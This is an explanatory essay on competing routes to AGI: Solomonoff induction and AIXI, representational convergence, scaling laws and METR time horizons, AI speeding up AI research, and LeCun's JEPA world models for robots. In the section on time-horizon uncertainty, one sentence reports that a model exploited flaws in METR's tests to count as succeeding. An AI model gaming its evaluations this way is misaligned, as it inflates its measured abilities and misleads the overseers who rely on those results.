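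Grau-Moya, Genewein and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Universal Predictors*, tried to train networks to approximate Solomonoff's method. They generated training sequences by running programs on universal Turing machines, idealised computers that can run any program, and trained networks to predict the output. The two programs from earlier show why this might work. Tossing coins to write programs will produce the 3-bit program four times as often as the 5-bit one. Four out of five training sequences that begin with the data in question will then continue with a 1, so a network that minimises its loss should learn to give a 1 a probability of 0.8. Its prediction would reflect Solomonoff's weighting without the network ever listing the programs. The team, which included Hutter, concluded that networks trained on such data can learn universal prediction strategies. This is encouraging evidence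 that ordinary training can move a network towards the ideal, though a network with a fixed amount of computation per step can't run every program, however long it trains.

### Different approximations of one ideal

No computer can run AIXI, because the last sum in its formula covers all programs, including ones that never finish, and no general procedure can identify those in advance. Hutter calls AIXI "limit-computable", meaning that a computer could keep improving its guess at the right action forever, with no way to confirm that the guess was right. *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction* (2026) cites a stronger result by the philosopher Tom Sterkenburg, that no computable approximation can have any of the optimality properties of Solomonoff's method.

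That is a problem for the convergence argument, because every system anyone builds is an approximation, and approximations of the same ideal need not resemble each other. Two floor plans of a building might each be right about 80% of the corridors and still disagree about 40% of them, if their mistakes don't overlap. A pretrained language model and a chess program both leave out most of the equation, but different parts of it.

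The ideal isn't unique, because a program's length depends on the programming language, or more exactly on the universal machine that runs it. On a machine where the 3-bit program takes 5 bits and the 5-bit program takes 3, the probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2 are swapped. This does little lasting harm to pure prediction, because more data will expose the wrong program. Leike and Hutter (2015) note in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* that changing the machine changes the number of wrong predictions only by a constant.

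Leike and Hutter show that, for an agent that acts, the harm can be permanent. They construct a machine that makes AIXI nearly certain that any departure from a fixed routine leads to zero reward for the rest of its life. Suppose rewards range from 0 to 1 and AIXI expects more than 0.1 from the routine. The construction makes it about 91% sure that departing would lead to zero reward, so it expects at most about 0.09 from departing and keeps to the routine. It therefore never collects the evidence that would correct its belief. If the task is to predict bits and the routine gets only every third bit right, AIXI will keep earning a third of the available reward, though tossing a coin would earn half. Leike and Hutter also prove that for any computable routine, including doing nothing, some machine gives that routine a nearly maximal score on the measure of intelligence associated with AIXI.

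Hutter is an author of that paper, which gives its criticism of his own theory some extra weight. The obvious defence is that these machines are contrived, and the paper agrees that they should count as unnatural, but nobody has found a principled way to pick a natural one. Requiring that programs can be translated from some reference machine with little added length only moves the problem to the choice of reference machine. Adding extra exploration helps, but it makes the agent try actions that it expects to greatly reduce its reward. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) still describes AIXI as optimal in the precise sense that no other agent gets more reward on average across all computable environments, but the weights in that average depend on the machine.

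The remaining case for convergence applies to predictors, which have a reason to arrive at the same forecasts if they see enough of the same data. Agents that choose their own data have much less reason to converge, since even AIXI learns to predict the results of the actions it takes but generally not of those it avoids. The equation also concerns only behaviour, so two systems could make identical forecasts while working entirely differently inside.

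### Comparing networks from the inside

Huh and colleagues claim that the internal representations of networks trained on different data for different purposes are converging on "a shared statistical model of reality". They named the idea after Plato's allegory of the cave, in which prisoners see only the shadows of things on a wall. Photographs and sentences would be different shadows of one world, and a network that learns enough from either should arrive at the same model of that world.

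To test this, the researchers had to compare a model that takes only images with a model that takes only text. Each model turns its input into a long list of numbers, but the numbers in one list have no direct counterparts in the other, so the researchers compared which inputs each model places close together. They took 1,024 images from Wikipedia with their captions. For each image, they found the ten other images that the vision model placed closest to it, and for its caption, the ten other captions that the language model placed closest. If three of those ten images have their captions among the ten closest captions, the pair scores 0.3. The alignment between the two models is the average score over all pairs. Perfect agreement gives 1, and chance gives about 0.01.

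Language models that were better at predicting text aligned better with vision models. The highest alignment score was only 0.16, which is about 16 times the chance level but far below the maximum of 1. Huh and colleagues leave open whether the gap is noise or real disagreement. Among 78 vision models, those that did well on a wide range of tasks resembled each other more than the weak ones did.

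"The Platonic Representation Hypothesis" suggests three reasons why different networks might develop similar internal representations. Fewer representations work for many tasks than for a few, so training on more tasks leaves less room for networks to differ. Larger networks are more likely to find the best solution, if there is one. Networks also tend towards simple solutions. This loosely resembles Solomonoff induction, which gives more weight to simpler hypotheses.

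The paper also has a small mathematical model of how the convergence could come about. Certain networks learn to make the similarity of two things equal to

log [P(a, b) / (P(a)P(b))]

which measures how much more often a and b occur together than they would by chance. If lighthouses appear in 1% of scenes, the sea in 5% and both in 0.4%, they occur together eight times as often as chance predicts, and with base-2 logarithms the similarity is 3. The frequencies belong to the world, so a network could learn the same 3 from photographs or from text. The proof requires every event to have exactly one image and one description, however, with nothing lost in either. Huh and colleagues admit that this fails for a total solar eclipse, which words can't fully convey, and for "I believe in the freedom of speech", which is hard to photograph.

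### Larger samples and better captions

*Escaping Plato's Cave* (2025) argued that most of the evidence was observational and coarse. The critiques of 2026 are more specific. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, found that larger networks get higher similarity scores partly for statistical reasons. Wider networks represent each input as a longer list of numbers, and on some measures longer lists look more alike by chance. Deeper networks have more pairs of layers to compare, so the best match, which is the one reported, is more likely to be high by chance. To correct for this, the researchers shuffled the captions so that they no longer matched the images, and counted only similarity above the scores this produced. On measures of the overall layout, most of the convergence disappeared. On one of these, the correlation between similarity and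 the language model's ability fell from 0.86 to 0.45, while on the neighbour measure it stayed near 0.85. Gröger and colleagues conclude that networks are becoming more alike in which things they place close together, but not in how far apart they place them.

Even the agreement about neighbours may be rather crude. *Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) compared the models' ten nearest neighbours in collections of up to 15 million image-text pairs. As the collection grew, the score for one vision model and one language model fell from 0.135 to 0.008. In a small collection, the nearest neighbours of a car are just the other cars, so any two models that can distinguish cars from castles will agree. In a huge one, the vision model finds cars photographed from the same angle, while the language model finds captions that name the same make. Matching ten items among millions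 is a severe test, but pairs of vision models and pairs of language models still scored between 0.35 and 0.62 on it. When the nearest 1% of the collection counted as neighbours instead, the agreement between image and text held steady at every size.

The captions might have left out details such as the angle of the car, so Koepke and colleagues tested captions of up to 500 words. Longer captions increased the agreement between language and vision models, but the gain levelled off at 100 to 250 words, with agreement still well below that between two vision models. The models seem to share broad categories but arrange the details within them differently.

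Researchers still disagree about whether better language models keep moving closer to vision models. Koepke and colleagues found that recent language models no longer follow the original trend on tests of knowledge and reasoning. Herbst, Roschmann and colleagues (2026), in *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?*, attribute this to the short, noisy Wikipedia captions. When they used careful human descriptions, they found a correlation of 0.66 between alignment and scores on a general-knowledge test across 21 language models. Alignment between image and text models was also above 0.3, higher than for two well-known systems trained specifically to match images with text, though pairs of models of the same kind reached about 0.5. But Herbst and colleagues again used 1,024 image-text pairs and ten neighbours, so their result supports a trend in coarse agreement and doesn't address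 the objection about detail.

### Shared data and shared abilities

If the coarse agreement is real, it might come from the world, as Huh and colleagues think, or from the people who build the models. The vision model in most of these comparisons, DINOv2, is itself a transformer, like the language models. Both kinds learn from what people chose to photograph or write about, and Koepke and colleagues say that overlapping internet data should lead to agreement about broad categories. Huh and colleagues themselves mention that researchers' preferences and the available hardware push designs in similar directions. A better test would compare networks with different designs whose data had different origins, such as a robot's own sensor readings and a library of books. Huh and colleagues report that robotics has not yet shown the same degree of convergence, which they attribute partly to slow and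 expensive hardware.

Philosophers also object to the measurements. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) argues that statistical similarity can't settle what a representation is about. If every lighthouse in the collection stands by the sea, two models could agree on all the neighbours even though one detects lighthouses and the other detects water. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) accepts that models trained on different kinds of data share structure but rejects the Platonic explanation, arguing that reality is not a representation, so representations can't converge to it. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) adds that there is no consensus on what the common endpoint would be.

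Similar representations don't give models similar abilities, which is the larger difficulty for someone choosing between research paths. DINOv2 and a language model can represent the same scenes as alike, but DINOv2 can't answer a question, plan a route or write a proof. Herbst and colleagues found no significant link between representational alignment and scores on a test of school mathematics, although Huh and colleagues had seen one among earlier models. Conversely, Koepke and colleagues cite two studies from 2025 in which models behaved alike even though their internal representations did not match.

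These comparisons also cover only networks that learn from images, sound, video and text. They have not included AlphaZero's network, a library of synthesised programs or a set of hand-written rules, and Huh and colleagues expect convergence only among systems that must do well at many tasks. Their evidence gives some support to the hope that a language model can learn the broad layout of the visible world from text, but much less to the idea that search, program synthesis and RL are all approaching the same solution.

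## The case that scaling language models is enough, or leads to what replaces them

People who expect language models to lead to AGI don't need the research paths to converge in theory, as long as one of them keeps working. They make two claims that are easily confused. One is that more pretraining, RL and test-time compute will be enough to get language models to AGI. The other is that an idea is still missing but will be found soon, perhaps with the help of language models. The second claim could be true even if the first is false, and it needs different evidence.

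### What a scaling law predicts

Confidence in scaling grew out of a regularity in pretraining. A network's loss, which measures how badly it predicts the next token, falls smoothly as developers add compute, and the fall roughly follows a power law:

L = E + A·C^(−α)

C is the training compute as a multiple of some starting run. E is the loss that no amount of compute removes, because text is never fully predictable, and A is the removable loss at the start. The exponent α sets how quickly the removable part shrinks. With made-up values of E = 1.5 bits per token, A = 1 and α = 0.1, the law gives these results:

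| Compute | Loss (bits per token) | Typical probability given to the right token |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 2.50 | 18% |
| 10 | 2.29 | 20% |
| 100 | 2.13 | 23% |
| 1,000 | 2.00 | 25% |

Each tenfold increase in compute removes about a fifth of the remaining removable loss, so halving that loss takes about a thousand times the compute. The gains shrink but never stop, and a developer can forecast the loss of a large training run from a series of small ones.

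The law doesn't predict what a model with a loss of 2.00 can do. The model might have reached that loss by learning more street names or by learning to find a route. The law also assumes that the developer can supply enough data as the model grows, and a curve fitted to past runs may not hold for much larger ones. To argue that lower loss will lead to AGI, defenders of scaling need either a reason to think that prediction leads that far or a trend in what models can do.

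### Adam Brown's argument

Adam Brown, a physicist at Google DeepMind, offered such a reason in Pioneer Works' *Deep Thoughts of Artificial Minds*, a public debate with LeCun. According to the news site The Decoder, he compared training to biological evolution, in which a simple rule, more offspring, produced very complex creatures over enough generations. Minimising prediction error is also a simple rule, and on a large enough scale it could produce abilities that nobody designed. Brown pointed out that models solve Olympiad problems that were not in their training data, and that researchers have found circuits for mathematics inside them that nobody programmed. He saw no sign of saturation.

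One of LeCun's objections was that language models train on more text than a person could read in thousands of lifetimes, yet struggle with basic physical tasks, while a child learns intuitive physics in a few months. According to TeamDay's *Do LLMs Understand?*, Brown answered that a cat learns to walk in a week and a human takes a year, but that doesn't make the cat smarter. This is a good reply for chess, where AlphaZero could generate as many games as it needed, but a weaker one for a job with only a few weeks of examples to learn from.

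The Olympiad results are also weaker support for Brown's claim if it is about next-token prediction alone, because developers had trained those models with RL as well. The comparison with evolution can also count against scaling. In *Do confident short timelines make sense?*, Tsvi argues that evolution searched through many designs for a learning brain and kept the ones that grew into capable minds. Training only adjusts the weights inside one design that people chose. Tsvi thinks a strong mind needs many algorithmic ideas and that humans have found few of them. He asks what justifies inferring from "models keep learning new tasks" that "models will soon manage truly novel ones".

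### Time horizons

The usual answer to Tsvi is a trend line, and the best-known one comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes how it measures the length of task a model can handle. Skilled professionals attempt tasks in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and the average time of those who succeed becomes the length of the task. (Where no reliable time exists, METR mostly uses an expert's estimate.) An AI agent then attempts each task several times, usually with an automatic check of the result. Finally, METR fits a curve to the agent's successes and failures. In the form that METR (2026) gives, slightly rearranged, the chance of success on a task of length t is

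p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

When t equals h, the chance of success is one half, so h is the 50% time horizon. The slope β determines how quickly that chance falls as tasks get longer. If h is 12 hours and β is 0.6, the model has a 40% chance of completing a 24-hour task, and its 80% horizon is about 1.2 hours.

A 12-hour horizon refers to tasks that take people 12 hours. Agents usually finish much faster, so it doesn't mean that the model works unattended for that long. The 50% success rate at that length is an average across tasks, and the chance of success on each task can be higher or lower. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

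Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, put the doubling time of the horizon at about 210 days historically, 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025. By February 2026, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had reached about 12 hours. This growth is the main evidence for the scaling view. Greenblatt also noted that large increases in RL and several training runs much bigger than GPT-4's had brought steady progress but no very large jump, which is less helpful to that view.

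The latest models are nearly too capable for the test to measure. When METR evaluated Claude Mythos Preview in the spring of 2026, The Decoder reported that only five of the test's 228 tasks take 16 hours or more. METR has no task longer than 30 hours. One broken task or lucky success changes the success rate on those five tasks by 20 percentage points. Results above 16 hours therefore depend mostly on the shape of the fitted curve, and METR calls them unreliable.

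Even below that limit, the estimates are uncertain. Opus 4.6 scored 11 hours 59 minutes on the full set and 7 hours 11 minutes without the publicly available tasks, a gap due mainly to its strong results on a handful of research-engineering problems. Replacing its results on tasks under 15 minutes with perfect scores would actually lower its 50% horizon from 12 hours to 9, because the fitted curve would no longer have to stay shallow to account for a few failures on these short tasks. METR (2026) also found that GPT-5.6 Sol exploited flaws in the tests more often than any other public model METR had evaluated with the same basic agent software, so its horizon depended heavily on how the evaluators counted those cheating attempts.

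However, an error of a factor of two is only one doubling, or about four and a half months at the 2025 pace. These flaws distort a single model's score more than the trend.

The choice of tasks is a more serious limit. The tasks are self-contained and have clear success criteria, and METR found that performance drops substantially when people judge the work as a whole. In November 2026, METR published an update. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues' *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026) uses longer and more open-ended tasks. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), some capabilities are still growing exponentially, but models remain weaker at tasks that need judgement. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff considered none of the results useful.

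### The capabilities index

The Epoch Capabilities Index, from the research group Epoch AI, combines scores from many benchmarks into one number, so people can still compare models after any single test becomes too easy. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* gives a rule of thumb that about five points on the index correspond to one doubling of METR's 80% horizon.

People use conversions of this kind to estimate horizons above METR's upper limit. Forecasting AI Futures' *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* converted the rise in the index from Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview into 2.86 doublings of the 50% horizon in two months. Starting from 12 hours, that gives 87 hours, more than two working weeks. No task in METR's set is close to that long, so the figure is an extrapolation from an index of other tests.

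Naam compares such estimates with what companies report about their own work. At Google, agents succeed on 80% of tasks that take about nine minutes. At OpenAI, the equivalent task length is about 16 minutes after he adjusts for unclear instructions and faulty tools. The index implies a horizon 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's. Part of the gap is expected, because METR times people who are new to a project, and an expert who knows it well might be up to ten times faster.

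A constant gap would be a smaller problem for the scaling view than a growing one. Five doublings would make up a gap of 33 times, which would take less than two years at the 2025 pace. But Naam finds that the gap is widening, because the OpenAI figure grew much more slowly than the forecasts from June to October 2026. That finding covers only four months at one company. If the gap keeps widening, the benchmark trend will become less and less useful for predicting when models can do a researcher's job.

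### Limits on data and cost

Even if the trend is real, developers could run out of the human-written text that pretraining depends on. Abram, who argues against Tsvi in their exchange, accepts that this limits pretraining, but argues that laboratories have already raised the limit twice. Training on human ratings moved it from what people can write to what people can recognise as good. RL with verifiable rewards raised it again, because a program can grade answers that no person has written. Abram also mentions the BabyLM Challenge, in which researchers train language models on about as much language as a human learner gets. With some design changes and repeated passes over the data, the models roughly matched GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model. This shows that models can use data much better than they usually do, though GPT-2 is far less capable than today's models.

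RL avoids the shortage of text but provides less feedback per token. In pretraining, a passage of 50,000 tokens gives the model 50,000 corrections, while in the basic form of RL with verifiable rewards, an attempt of the same length gives it one mark, right or wrong. Longer tasks need longer attempts, so each mark takes more computation as developers move on to the work they care about most. Test-time compute has a similar problem. If each doubling of compute brings the same gain, as it roughly did for the early reasoning models, ten such gains take about a thousand times the computation.

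Defenders can answer that training makes some of this cost temporary. AlphaGo Zero learned to find immediately what it had previously found only by search, and a language model can likewise learn from its own long attempts. The cost may also be worth paying. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* update of November, the median OpenAI researcher used $2,400 worth of agents a day, at list prices, in October 2026. Researchers said they would give up a median of 30% of their team's compute to keep the agents for three months. High costs could therefore slow the first route to AGI without closing it.

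Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, objects more broadly that the age of scaling has given way to an age of research. If he is right, new ideas will now matter more than larger training runs with existing methods. But research and scaling are not entirely separate, because the reasoning models of 2024 came from a research idea that then gave developers something new to scale. Someone can accept Sutskever's claim and still expect AGI soon if they think researchers will find the next idea quickly.

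### How long a missing idea might take

Scott Alexander took up that possibility on his blog, Astral Codex Ten, in May 2026, in response to people who say that AGI needs a new paradigm and is therefore too far off to worry about. He estimates the wait for a new paradigm using Lindy's Law, a rule of thumb that something will probably last about as long again as it already has. The transformer was nine years old and modern deep learning sixteen, so he expects another advance as big as the transformer in nine years and one as big as deep learning in sixteen.

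The rule follows from assuming that today is a random point in the interval between two paradigms. Suppose a years have passed and T remain. The share of the interval already over, a/(a + T), is then equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. The wait is longer than t years exactly when that share is below a/(a + t), so

P(T > t) = a/(a + t)

If the idea has a 25% chance of arriving within t years, the chance of a longer wait is 3/4. Solving a/(a + t) = 3/4 gives t = a/3, which is 3 years for a = 9 and 5.3 years for a = 16. Alexander concludes that even someone who insists that a new paradigm is needed should see a 25% chance of one within three to five years, about as soon as people who trust language models expect AGI.

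To test how much this depends on his choice of formula, we can try a simple alternative in which big ideas arrive at a constant average rate, no matter how long ago the last one came.

| Assumption | Years until a 25% chance | Years until a 50% chance |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Lindy's Law, a = 9 | 3.0 | 9.0 |
| Lindy's Law, a = 16 | 5.3 | 16.0 |
| Constant rate, one idea every 9 years | 2.6 | 6.2 |
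| Constant rate, two ideas in the 59 years since 1967 | 8.5 | 20.4 |
| Constant rate, one every 9 years, and AGI needs two | 8.7 | 15.1 |

The 25% figure depends heavily on the assumed rate and the number of missing ideas, but hardly at all on the shape of the formula. The fourth row uses Alexander's own list of landmarks, in which deep learning and the transformer are the only shifts of this size since the multi-layer perceptron of 1967. He would reply that the field now has far more researchers than it had for most of those years. He thinks such growth usually offsets the increasing difficulty of finding new ideas, and will more than offset it now. That is a decent reason to prefer a recent rate, but it doesn't help with the last row.

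His argument works well against the people he was answering, because a 25% chance within five years is enough to worry about. It gives weaker support to the claim that a missing idea would barely delay AGI. His own formula implies an even chance of waiting more than nine years for an advance like the transformer, and a 10% chance of waiting more than 81.

Alexander also considers how long it takes to put a new idea to use. Five years passed between the transformer and ChatGPT, but he says most of that time went into scaling up, and laboratories already have the computers. This is plausible for a method that runs on the same chips and learns from the same data, but less so for one that needs, say, years of recordings from robots. He expects laboratories to stay with language models for as long as scaling works, then spend "a few months of confusion" trying existing proposals. That is much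 more optimistic than his formula, and it can only happen if one of those proposals is nearly ready.

### Whether language models will find their successor

The wait would be shorter if language models did much of the research themselves. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) names an automated AI researcher as one of the company's goals, with a target date of March 2028. On this view, it doesn't matter much whether language models are the final design, as long as they are good enough to help build the next one.

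Such a loop sustains itself only if research speed grows faster than the work each new improvement requires. Suppose the first round takes 12 months and each round makes research 1.5 times as fast. If each round needs 1.3 times as much work as the one before, the second takes 10.4 months and later rounds keep getting shorter. If each needs 1.8 times as much, the second takes 14.4 months and later rounds keep getting longer, even though AI is doing more and more of the work.

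The most detailed outside evidence comes from Anthropic, which let METR staff examine its internal data and interview employees over eleven weeks. Since October 2025, Anthropic's models have improved 1.9 times as fast as before on the company's own version of the Epoch index, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, which fits Sutskever's emphasis on research better than an explanation based only on larger training runs. Marketplace's *What happens if AI becomes its own successor?* (2026) reported that METR attributed perhaps 80% of the acceleration to AI. If that estimate is right, progress without AI's help would have been about 1.2 times as fast as before.

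These numbers are uncertain. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that other reasonable analyses gave anything from 1.1 to 2.9, and that including every developer's models gave 1.4. Zvi finds the acceleration convincing, but concedes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that public models alone could show a single step up at Mythos and an otherwise unchanged rate. Naam cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the speed-up. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders can't settle the question.

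Employees' estimates don't help much either. Anthropic staff who used its best internal model thought it made them about 12 times as productive. If that were right and their effort were the main limit on progress, the pace of progress should have much more than doubled. In a review of an earlier Anthropic risk report, METR (2026) had already judged a staff survey weak evidence, partly because people are bad at answering such questions.

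OpenAI's figures come from the tasks its researchers hand to agents. Between March and October 2026, the estimated share that agents completed on their own rose from 23% to 46% for tasks of two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for tasks of four to eight hours. Their success rate was 79% for monitoring training runs but only 25% for writing code for the systems that run finished models. OpenAI says humans are still central, and TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* adds that agents still struggle with research judgement and planning experiments.

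There is good evidence that AI speeds up AI research, but no proof yet of a self-sustaining loop. METR saw no significant bottleneck that would stop further acceleration, although the redactions cover its analysis of bottlenecks. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) includes a statement by Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish that METR thinks the pace could increase further by default but concludes that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own. Even Zvi, who expects very fast progress, puts the chance of fully automated AI research in 2027 at under 50% in *Quickly, There's No Time*.

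Finding a successor to language models is also unusually hard for language models themselves. When choosing a new research direction, success is slow to confirm and RL is hard to apply, and METR's figure of 1.9 is for progress on well-specified tasks. Abram answers that models could keep some basic limitations compared with people and still be capable enough to take over the work of fixing AI's shortcomings, which would speed up progress greatly. How much time that saves depends on how much of the research they can speed up. If AI doubled the speed of every part of research, an idea three years away would arrive in 18 months. If it doubled only the speed of running experiments, and experiments took half of researchers' time, the same idea would arrive in 27 months.

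## The case for world models learned from perception

Yann LeCun thinks the idea missing from AI is to have machines learn world models. In his April 2026 lecture at Brown University, he said that almost none of today's AI agents can predict the results of their actions. He considers choosing actions without such predictions very bad and perhaps dangerous. He doesn't think larger language models will fix this. He argues that their errors compound, that text contains too little of the world, and that the method that works for words fails for video. His alternative is the Joint Embedding Predictive Architecture (JEPA), which can already guide a robot arm through short tasks.

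### Errors that compound

A language model writes one token at a time, and each token becomes part of the input for the next. Suppose every token has a chance e of being wrong, independently of the others, and a single wrong token spoils the answer. An answer of n tokens is then right with probability

(1 − e)ⁿ

With e = 0.01 and n = 1,000, this is about 0.00004, or one answer in 23,000. LeCun concludes that long answers are bound to go wrong and that the method itself is the cause.

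The arithmetic is correct, but both assumptions are doubtful. Errors may not be independent. If one answer in ten has mistakes in a tenth of its tokens and the other nine have none, the average error rate is 1%, but 90% of answers are right. Real failures do cluster, as GPT-5's did in METR's tests. If its failures had come from random slips, most of the longer tasks should have had mixed results across repeated attempts, but only about a third did.

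A wrong token also doesn't have to spoil the answer. A reasoning model can notice a mistake and correct it, and a coding agent can run tests. If it repairs 99 of every 100 errors, the effective error rate falls to 0.0001 and the chance of getting 1,000 tokens right rises to about 90%. The formula still applies to uncaught errors. An agent that writes 100,000 tokens during a task and succeeds half the time can make no more than about seven uncaught errors per million tokens. That standard is demanding, but the formula gives no reason to think that models can't meet it.

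World models have the same weakness, because they also look ahead by building on their own predictions. *V-JEPA 2* (Assran, Bardes and colleagues, 2025), which LeCun co-wrote, reports that its model's predictions get worse the further ahead it looks. The robot in the study limits this problem by taking one action, checking its camera and planning again, much as a coding agent does by running its tests. So the argument counts against any system that works for a long time without feedback, whether it predicts words or scenes.

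### What a child sees

LeCun's comparison of text with a child's experience is probably his best-known argument. By his figures, as reported in The Decoder, a language model might train on 30 trillion words. A four-year-old's optic nerve carries about 20 megabytes a second, so the child has already taken in roughly 10¹⁴ bytes, about as much data as the largest language models. *A toddler beats ChatGPT* (Dina, 2026) reports that he made the same case in Paris in July 2026.

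These figures are inconsistent. A child who is awake for 11 hours a day has been awake for about 16,000 hours by the age of four, or 58 million seconds. At 20 megabytes a second, that makes 1.2 × 10¹⁵ bytes, over ten times LeCun's total. His total would be about right at 2 megabytes a second. Correcting the total strengthens his case, provided that bytes measure useful information.

Byte counts are a poor measure of how much there is to learn from data. Random static takes up as many bytes as a film, but there is nothing to learn from it. Much of what a child sees nearly repeats the moment before, and LeCun designed JEPA to discard most visual detail, so he can hardly count every byte as useful. Text is much denser, because people have already picked out what seemed worth writing down. One sentence can state a result that took many observations to establish, such as that heavy and light stones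 fall equally fast. People who are born blind grow up intelligent without any of the bytes in LeCun's calculation, although they learn a lot from touch and hearing.

V-JEPA 2, the video model that Assran and colleagues built at Meta, allows a rough test. It learned from more than a million hours of video, over 60 times as many hours as a four-year-old has been awake, yet it understands the world far less well than a four-year-old does. Expanding its training set from 2 million to 22 million videos raised its average accuracy on six recognition tests by only one percentage point. The comparison with a child isn't quite fair, since a child also moves around, touches things and sees more sharply. But it suggests that how a learner uses its data matters more than the number of bytes. LeCun could accept that, since he is proposing a new way to learn.

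LeCun's argument is partly right, because text omits things nobody bothers to write down, such as how hard to grip a paper cup. That is a good reason to train on video and touch. But many developers already give language models video, so LeCun also needs to show that predicting tokens is the wrong way to learn from video.

### Predicting less than every detail

A language model can handle uncertainty about the next word by giving a probability to every token in its finite vocabulary. Doing the same for every possible image is impossible. Even for a small picture, 256 pixels on each side with 256 shades of grey, the number of possible images has more than 157,000 digits. A network that has to make a single guess instead tends to blur the alternatives. If a person in a corridor reaches a fork and is equally likely to turn left or right, the guess with the smallest average squared error shows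 half a person in each direction, which never happens.

LeCun says that attempts to learn by predicting video pixels have failed for 20 years. This is out of date as a claim about producing convincing video. A diffusion model starts from random noise and removes it step by step until one possible picture remains, so it doesn't have to list or average the alternatives. In the corridor example, it would show a whole person turning one way. LeCun's argument is stronger for planning. A robot looking for a door doesn't need the pattern on the carpet, and generating that pattern for every plan it considers takes a lot of computation.

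JEPA leaves such details out. V-JEPA 2 learns this way:

1. The training program cuts a video clip into small patches and hides some of them.
2. An encoder turns the visible patches into vectors, lists of numbers that represent what is there.
3. A predictor uses these to guess the vectors of the hidden patches.
4. A second encoder, which sees the whole clip, computes the actual vectors, and training reduces the difference.

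If the predictor guesses (3, 1) and the actual vector is (4, 1), the error is 1. Because the targets are vectors rather than pixels, the encoders can leave out unpredictable details, such as the exact position of every leaf on a tree.

This freedom creates a problem called collapse. If the encoders turned every video into (0, 0), the predictor would always be right and the system would have learned nothing. To prevent this, V-JEPA 2's training adjusts only the first encoder and the predictor. The second encoder's weights are a slowly updated moving average of the first's, so training can't simply reduce the error by moving the second encoder's outputs towards the predictor's guesses. Newer versions instead add a penalty unless the vectors spread out in a bell-shaped cloud, which discourages giving every video the same vector.

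Prediction in representation space doesn't remove uncertainty about things that matter. If the robot needs to know which way the person will turn, V-JEPA 2's predictor still gives one answer and no probabilities. *From Generation to Simulation* (2026), a survey, mentions a version that represents several possible futures, but its developers have studied it only in theory and on toy problems. *Frozen in a Frame* (2026) points out that many JEPA world models learn to predict the representation of a single next frame, which can't show velocity. A still picture of a ball in mid-air looks the same whether the ball is rising or falling. The paper's fix is to represent position and motion separately, which improves planning.

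### From predictions to robot actions

To control a robot, Assran and colleagues kept the trained encoder fixed and added a new predictor with 300 million parameters. They trained the predictor on less than 62 hours of video of a robot arm, together with the arm's movements, to predict how each movement would change the scene. The training used no rewards and no labels for the arm's intended task.

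The researchers set a task by showing the system a photograph of the desired result. The encoder turns the photograph into a goal vector g and the current camera image into a vector z. The system then looks for the actions a that minimise

‖P(a, z) − g‖

where P(a, z) is the predicted result of the actions and the bars stand for the sum of the absolute differences. If g is (4, 1), and moving left would lead to (3, 1) while moving right would lead to (1, 2), the distances are 1 and 4, so the arm moves left. In practice the system samples 800 candidates, keeps the best, samples new ones near them, and repeats this ten times before it moves.

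The team tested this on arms in two laboratories absent from the training data and compared it with Octo, a model that imitates human demonstrations. The table gives average success rates over ten trials per task in each laboratory.

| Task | V-JEPA 2, cup | V-JEPA 2, box | Octo, cup | Octo, box |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Grasp | 65% | 25% | 15% | 0% |
| Move while holding the object | 75% | 75% | 15% | 70% |
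| Pick up and place | 80% | 65% | 15% | 10% |

This is impressive for 62 hours of robot video, though with only 20 trials per task, chance could have affected the results a lot. The robot did better at picking up and placing an object than at just grasping it, even though the longer task includes a grasp, but it had more help with the longer task. The researchers gave the system three photographs, of the grasp, the approach and the final position, and told it how long to work towards each. They also tried camera positions by hand until one worked well.

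The same team also planned with Cosmos, a video generator that they adapted to the robot. Cosmos took four minutes to choose each action and never completed the pick-and-place task. V-JEPA 2 took 16 seconds and compared ten times as many candidates, so it was about 150 times as fast per candidate. This is the best direct evidence for LeCun's view that planning should not involve pixels, but it comes from only one video model, whose developers had not prepared it for this use.

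### Larger and deeper JEPAs

Meta continued this work after LeCun left. In *RoboJEPA*, Zholus, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2026) trained predictors of up to 8 billion parameters on 15,000 hours of video from 12 kinds of robot. They found a scaling law much like those for language models, and a curve fitted to the models of up to 2 billion parameters closely forecast the errors of the larger ones. In a simulated kitchen, a robot arm learned easier tasks first as training compute grew. It learned to reach a position at about 10²⁰ arithmetic operations, get around an obstacle at about 10²¹ and push an object at about 10²².

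Zholus and colleagues tested RoboJEPA on a real robot arm alongside two vision-language-action models, π0-FAST and π0.5. Such models start as language models that also handle images and are then trained to output robot movements. Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics is another such model.

| Task | RoboJEPA (8 billion parameters) | π0-FAST | π0.5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Grasp | 67% | 22% | 5% |
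| Lift | 50% | 12% | 0% |
| Pick up and place | 27% | 40% | 53% |

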